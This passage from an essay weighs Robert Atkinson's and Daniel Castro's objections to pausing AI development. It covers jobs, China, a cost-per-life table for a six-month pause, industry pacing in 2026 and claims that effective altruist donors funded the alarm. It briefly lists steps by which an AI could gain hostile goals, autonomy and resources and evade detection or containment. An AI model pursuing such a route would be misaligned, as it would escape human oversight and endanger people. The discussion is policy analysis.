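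His *Top 10* list applies the same reasoning to two remarks he heard at the forum. Someone had warned of unemployment as bad as in the Great Depression, and he replied that bad fiscal and monetary policy had made unemployment last so long then. Others wanted AI only to assist workers. If Americans had always thought that way, he wrote, the country would still have elevator operators and newspaper typesetters. But he did want Congress to help people who lost their jobs, through more retraining and better unemployment insurance, the latter paid for by a higher tax on employers.

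The record so far mostly supports Atkinson on mass unemployment. The Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech put the American unemployment rate at 4.3 percent in June 2026, after three months of significant job growth. A national rate can hide weak hiring in particular occupations, and he had conceded that language models might affect routine knowledge work more than earlier automation did.

His argument about wages works as an objection to a law that discourages firms from using AI, but much less well as an objection to the pause letter. Castro's list of what people would lose if AI arrived late included better healthcare and fewer accidents at work and on the road, but hospitals and factories could have kept using GPT-4 and older systems throughout the pause. Atkinson also told the Senate that few companies yet used AI in any significant way and that adoption would be slow. If so, most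 firms would hardly have noticed six months without a stronger model.

Competition with China is a better argument, and many people who fear AI accept it. Castro warned that a pause would let China gain an advantage, and Atkinson told the Senate that America needs AI to compete. Three years later, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build it first. IGP argued that a global pause would fail because rival governments would not trust each other to stop, each would have a strong reason to cheat, and nobody could enforce the agreement on a large power.

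Tegmark replied that America could win the race to uncontrollable AI and still be destabilized, or that humanity could even go extinct. Aguirre added that China requires companies to get approval before they release chatbots, so its government can evidently slow AI companies down when it wants to. The value of a lead over China depends on whether the winner can control what it has built, so the dispute is again about how dangerous AI is, and Atkinson thinks the danger is remote.

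### An illustration: pricing a six-month pause

The two sides disagree about how much a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction, and a calculation with illustrative figures shows why this matters. Suppose a six-month pause costs 0.5 percent of a world economy of $110 trillion, or $550 billion, and cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives on average, at about $690,000 each. American agencies often value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so by their standard the pause would be well worth its cost. If it reduced the risk by much less, it might not be.

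| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | about $69,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | about $690,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | about $69 million |
| None | 0 | not worth any price |

If the pause hands the lead to a less careful rival, people would pay $550 billion and face a higher risk. Castro could fairly add that delay would also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if the pause delayed a 1 percent fall in deaths by six months, some 300,000 more people would die, and the net saving in the main example would drop to 500,000 lives. But the table counts only people now alive, and anyone who also cares about future generations would value avoiding extinction far more.

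The risk figure matters more than any of these adjustments, and Castro denies that anyone can supply it. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), he responds to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent that there is "no empirical basis" for any such number. No AI system has ever tried to exterminate humanity on its own initiative, and nobody has a model that turns today's capabilities into a probability. He says that for this to happen, an AI system would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources. People would then have to fail to detect or contain it, and it would have to overcome every remaining obstacle.

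Castro is right that no data exist from which to calculate the figure, but he cannot treat it as negligible, because that is also an estimate. His list of five steps doesn't establish the size of the risk, which depends on how likely each step is. If each has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 3 percent, and the pause in the illustration would need to remove only about one three-hundredth of it. If each has a 10 percent chance, the risk is 1 in 100,000, which is smaller than the assumed cut, so no pause could achieve it.

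A high risk does not by itself justify a pause either. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure still has to explain what researchers would do in six months to make later systems safer, and Frank's remark about the lack of mature ideas suggests that in 2023 they could have done little. Frank also pointed out that NASA has spent $150 million a year tracking large asteroids, another small risk of disaster. That is a good precedent for cheap research, but a $550 billion pause would cost as much as more than 3,600 years of that programme. The asteroid risk is also easier to estimate, because astronomers can count asteroids.

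There is little disagreement about the less drastic measures. Castro supports testing for dangerous capabilities, better containment and monitoring, and alignment research. He adds that more capable AI could give researchers better safety tools, so slowing down might delay those tools as well as the danger. That is possible, but he has no more evidence for the size of this effect than Hubinger has for his 10 percent estimate.

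### What governments and companies did

The pause proposed in 2023 never happened, but the idea came back in 2026, mostly from people inside the industry. On 4 June, in a post that IGP quotes, Anthropic argued that it should be possible to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development in case society and safety research need time to catch up. It said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine.

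In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, went further and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

Some companies slowed down a little on their own. Sam Altman said that a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After Anthropic temporarily changed its pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. Later in September, Amodei wrote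 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he knew that slowing down could delay those cures.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said the main purpose was to improve security and alignment.

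The AI Futures Project was less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, since Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The project expected more from a rule that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, which it estimated would delay the full automation of such research by about two months. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. They also measure delay rather than safety, and six weeks of better security could be worth having even if it barely postponed dangerous capabilities.

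The estimate is a problem for both sides. Anyone who wants a pause has to stop much more than one training run to gain much time, which makes the pause more expensive and harder to verify. But a delay of a few days can hardly do the economic damage that Atkinson and Castro fear. It mainly hurts the company that slows down while its rivals carry on, so a cautious company has a reason other than panic to want binding rules for everyone.

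American law has changed much less than Atkinson's argument would suggest. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. The federal review of new models that President Trump ordered in June is voluntary, and so are the commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September. Atkinson's allies can argue that the rules stayed light because people like them resisted the alarm. In March, Castro (2026) praised the administration in *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* for recognising that America would not lead "by regulating from a place of fear". Even so, more than three years of prominent warnings had not produced the restrictive federal law he and Atkinson feared.

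Congress may still pass such a law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, and Democrats take control of both houses in January. Amodei wants narrower rules, but they would also be compulsory. They would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public.

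## Where Atkinson says the fear comes from

Atkinson believes the danger is remote, and to explain why so many people fear it, he has pointed to human psychology, elites who have turned against technology, and the hype that surrounds AI. Other critics say that wealthy donors in the effective altruism movement paid for the alarm. This has become the best-known explanation. Its most prominent advocate is David Sacks, who made the charge in 2025 while he was President Trump's adviser on AI. It is not clear whether Atkinson agrees.

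### Brains, elites and hype

On 8 October 2026 Atkinson published the essay *Techno-Doom Panics Are Wired Into Our Brains*. According to ITIF's summary, people react to uncertainty "with fear before reason catches up", and giving in to techno-doom panics is bad for humanity.

Five days earlier he was due to debate the motion that "the risks of artificial intelligence outweigh its benefits" at George Washington University. ITIF's *Do the Risks of Artificial Intelligence Outweigh Its Benefits?* (2026), the event announcement, lists him on the opposing side. Because the motion is about the overall balance, a speaker could oppose it while conceding that AI carries serious risks, but that would be harder for someone who thought extinction even a few percent likely.

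The psychological explanation probably has some truth in it, but it fits the general public better than it fits the people who raised the alarm. Most people can't check what an AI researcher tells them, and that uncertainty is frightening. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, however, had worked on neural networks for decades before they signed the extinction statement, so they had had plenty of time to reason about the technology.

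Brain wiring also can't explain why attitudes toward innovation change over time or differ between countries. On the 2024 ITIF podcast, Atkinson said the think tank's office has a poster of the Chicago World's Fair of the 1890s to remind staff how to think about the world. Visitors came from all over to see electricity and other novelties, he said, and "people were pumped". A week after the essay on panics, he published another arguing that China embraces innovation and the United States no longer does. Since Americans in the 1890s had the same kind of brain as Americans and Chinese people today, he needs another explanation for these differences.

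On the podcast, Atkinson blamed "the elite class". He said a techno-pessimist forty years ago was "some weirdo with a tinfoil hat", whereas now the pessimism appeared on the editorial pages of the New York Times. He thought much of the misinformation about technology was intentional, though he did not name anyone who had knowingly spread a falsehood. He also saw a change in both political parties. The old labour left had accepted innovation as long as workers got their share, but many of today's progressives seemed to him hostile to companies and to innovation itself. Some Republicans had also turned against large technology firms. His guest, James Pethokoukis, blamed decades of dystopian fiction and a deep hostility to economic growth.

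Atkinson had been saying much of this since before ChatGPT. In remarks that Governing quoted, apparently about ITIF's 2019 guide to the "techlash" (the public backlash against technology companies), he warned that the backlash had "created a mob mentality" and that the mob was "coming for innovation". He also allowed that technologies can pose real challenges. According to ITIF's *Let's Stop Scaring People About Technological Change* (2020), he complained that pundits "catastrophize" about the speed of technological change. ITIF's *Korea Should Not Import the West's Techlash* (2024) summarises an article he wrote for The Korea Times that year, in which he argued that a society that sees technology as an out-of-control force for harm will get worse policies and less innovation, and that the West is already in that position.

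This explanation is plausible for the mood in Washington but much less convincing for the extinction warnings, because a different elite issued them. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run companies that build AI. They clearly do not dislike technology, and they expect more from AI than Atkinson does.

Atkinson's article in The Ripon Forum uses the "hype cycle", a popular model in which a new technology passes through inflated expectations, then disappointment, then steady usefulness. He wrote that hype used to be mostly about a technology's benefits but is now mostly "about how bad things will get", which ITIF calls the "tech panic cycle". He blamed "pundits and AI leaders" for telling the public that AI matters more than the invention of fire. Someone who believes he is building the most powerful technology in history may well exaggerate both what it will achieve and what it could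 destroy, which would explain why the same executives make the largest promises and sign the gravest warnings.

Events so far don't fit the hype explanation well. Atkinson thought AI was already entering the phase of disappointment, and he cited an MIT study that found most companies were not getting the results they wanted from it. He still expected strong growth after "a few hiccups", according to ITIF's *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble* (2026), published in February. If inflated expectations were the main cause of the fear, it should have eased as disappointment set in. Instead, AI models kept improving quickly, and in September the extinction warning reached its largest audience yet, though disappointment among business customers may still come.

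### The charge against effective altruism

Some effective altruists are "longtermists", who think that preventing existential risks should take priority over more immediate causes. In November 2025 Sacks claimed on X that the movement's donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He called his target the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

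Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech industry culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted, and traced much of their money to a few donors. She named the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his exchange FTX collapsed. She estimated that they had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI, with by far the most coming from Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy. She concluded that the movement was "a top down one" and not a grassroots campaign.

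A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that technology had drastically improved human well-being and that AI had enormous potential. The spokesperson added that AI also posed "some unprecedented risks" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared that view. The organisation described its grants as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work". It did not dispute spending a great deal of money, and other evidence suggests that the money mattered.

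Some of that money reached Washington. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it supported. Horizon responded that its fellows held a range of views on AI policy. The Center for AI Policy, the AI Policy Institute and other new groups devoted to AI risk also opened that year. According to a scholarly chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, such funders and groups helped make a niche concern mainstream in the 2020s through their involvement in laboratories and policy debates, once generative AI had become popular.

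A donor who pays for staff in a busy legislature can influence what it discusses, even if every fellow is honest and independent. Congress has few AI experts of its own, so its members find it hard to turn down an adviser whose salary is already paid for. This is a fair reason to want such funding disclosed, and it gives some support to the idea that organised advocacy moved extinction up the agenda. But the advocates got much less than they wanted, since Congress has still not passed a law restricting AI.

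This influence probably didn't always work against Atkinson's aims, either. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), which attacked the movement from the left, said the Biden administration gave effective altruist think tanks easy access, and that they used it to present AI as a new arms race and push a hawkish line on China. Atkinson regards winning the contest with China as the main task of American economic policy. If Jacobin is right, some of the people Sacks accuses of holding America back were helping to argue for Atkinson's position on China.

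### What a billion dollars bought

Much of what Sacks called "propaganda money" was not spent on publicity. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy also funded technical research on alignment at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and Atkinson has asked for more safety research. A total that combines this research with campaigns for a pause is a poor measure of spending to change public opinion.

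Newer totals have the same weakness. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. Effective altruists also give to other causes, such as global health, so the figure doesn't measure one year's spending on fear of AI.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides Dustin Moskovitz's donations. The Chinese government controls the press, and many Chinese people have seen their living standards rise quickly along with new technology. To show that donations caused the gap, Sacks would need evidence that American opinion moved with the spending, or that people who saw the campaigns became more fearful than people who did not.

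Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, offered a better test. If donors had manufactured the distrust, people should fear what the donors fear. He told Roytburg that most people worried about "cheating, bias, job loss" and not about existential risk. He also thought the hundreds of organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map were "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks suggested, since groups can use similar language without coordinating. His argument about the public's worries was reasonable in 2025 but is weaker now that warnings of extinction have reached many more people, though their wider reach does not show that donors paid for it.

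The industry has organised as well. Leading the Future is a political group that opposes strict AI rules. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Its opponents, who include nonprofits with ties to effective altruism, have started their own campaign. Lawmakers now hear from wealthy donors on both sides, so discounting advice because a billionaire paid for it would mean discounting much of the advice they get.

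### Does the source of a fear matter?

If Atkinson and Sacks are both right that the alarm comes entirely from human anxiety and rich donors, then the alarm is not a reason to believe AI is dangerous, but it doesn't follow that AI is safe. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent before hearing any public alarm should keep that estimate, not lower it to zero, if the alarm was equally likely whether or not the danger is real. If the alarm was twice as likely in a world where the danger is real, the estimate should rise to just under 4 percent.

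Adelstein made the same point when he told Roytburg that a risk is no less serious just because some rich people believe in it. Atkinson's account of the panic can't show that the danger is remote, so he still needs his separate arguments for that. If those succeed, the account may help explain why people overestimated the danger.

Motives do matter when someone asks to be believed on trust. Dafoe and Russell gave an argument about badly chosen objectives that a reader can check without knowing who paid them. The extinction statement, by contrast, is one sentence and a list of names, and the names make it persuasive. Readers can fairly ask how many of the signatories reached their view independently. If a hundred of them had learned it from the same small circle, or depended on the same funder, their signatures would count for much less than a hundred separate judgements.

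Open Philanthropy did fund the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement. That could help explain why the statement appeared and got so much attention, but not why Hinton, who had spent his career building the technology, agreed with it. Many people who signed the pause letter, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, are not part of the effective altruism movement either. Turing and Wiener also expressed the worry decades before the movement existed.

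The science writer Philip Ball traces the fear to almost the opposite source from the one Sacks describes. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he adds that people who work in AI have mostly predicted badly and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. He and Sacks could each be partly right, since Open Philanthropy has funded research inside AI companies. But almost any belief about AI is useful to somebody, so finding a motive is much easier than showing that it produced the belief. Ball's account also has trouble explaining people like Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic before warning the public.

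ITIF's funding deserves the same scrutiny, since its donors include technology companies, many of which would benefit from the light regulation it recommends. That is a reason to check its figures and its choice of subjects, but it does not refute Atkinson's argument, based on more than a century of economic data, that automation need not cause lasting unemployment. Some of his proposals, such as the higher tax on employers, are hard to explain as favours to donors. The people Open Philanthropy pays are equally entitled to have their arguments judged on their merits.

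Many critics of the extinction warnings do not fit Atkinson's picture of an elite that has turned against technology, since such an elite would have little reason to reject the most frightening claim about it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects when superintelligence dominates the debate, because "highly capable models already demand urgent governance". The group, which concentrates on AI's present effects, also finds gaps in longtermism and effective altruism when people apply them to social and political questions. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, published soon after the pause letter, reported the related criticism that effective altruists neglect people who are suffering now. These critics agree with Atkinson that talk of extinction is a distraction, but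 they want governments to regulate today's AI more strictly.

A better way to decide whom to trust is to look at how well people have predicted events. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, argues that those who warned about AI have been right for ten years while those who dismissed it were repeatedly wrong. Rutger Bregman, a historian, was once a sceptic who thought that young researchers working on rogue AI were wasting their talent. His comparison is a useful answer to the claim that the warnings are only panic, although people who foresaw rapid progress could still be wrong about where it leads. It is also a little unfair to Atkinson, because the people Bregman describes as wrong are those who call AI a hoax or a bubble. Atkinson expects AI to be widely useful, and if he is mistaken, it is about how powerful AI can become.
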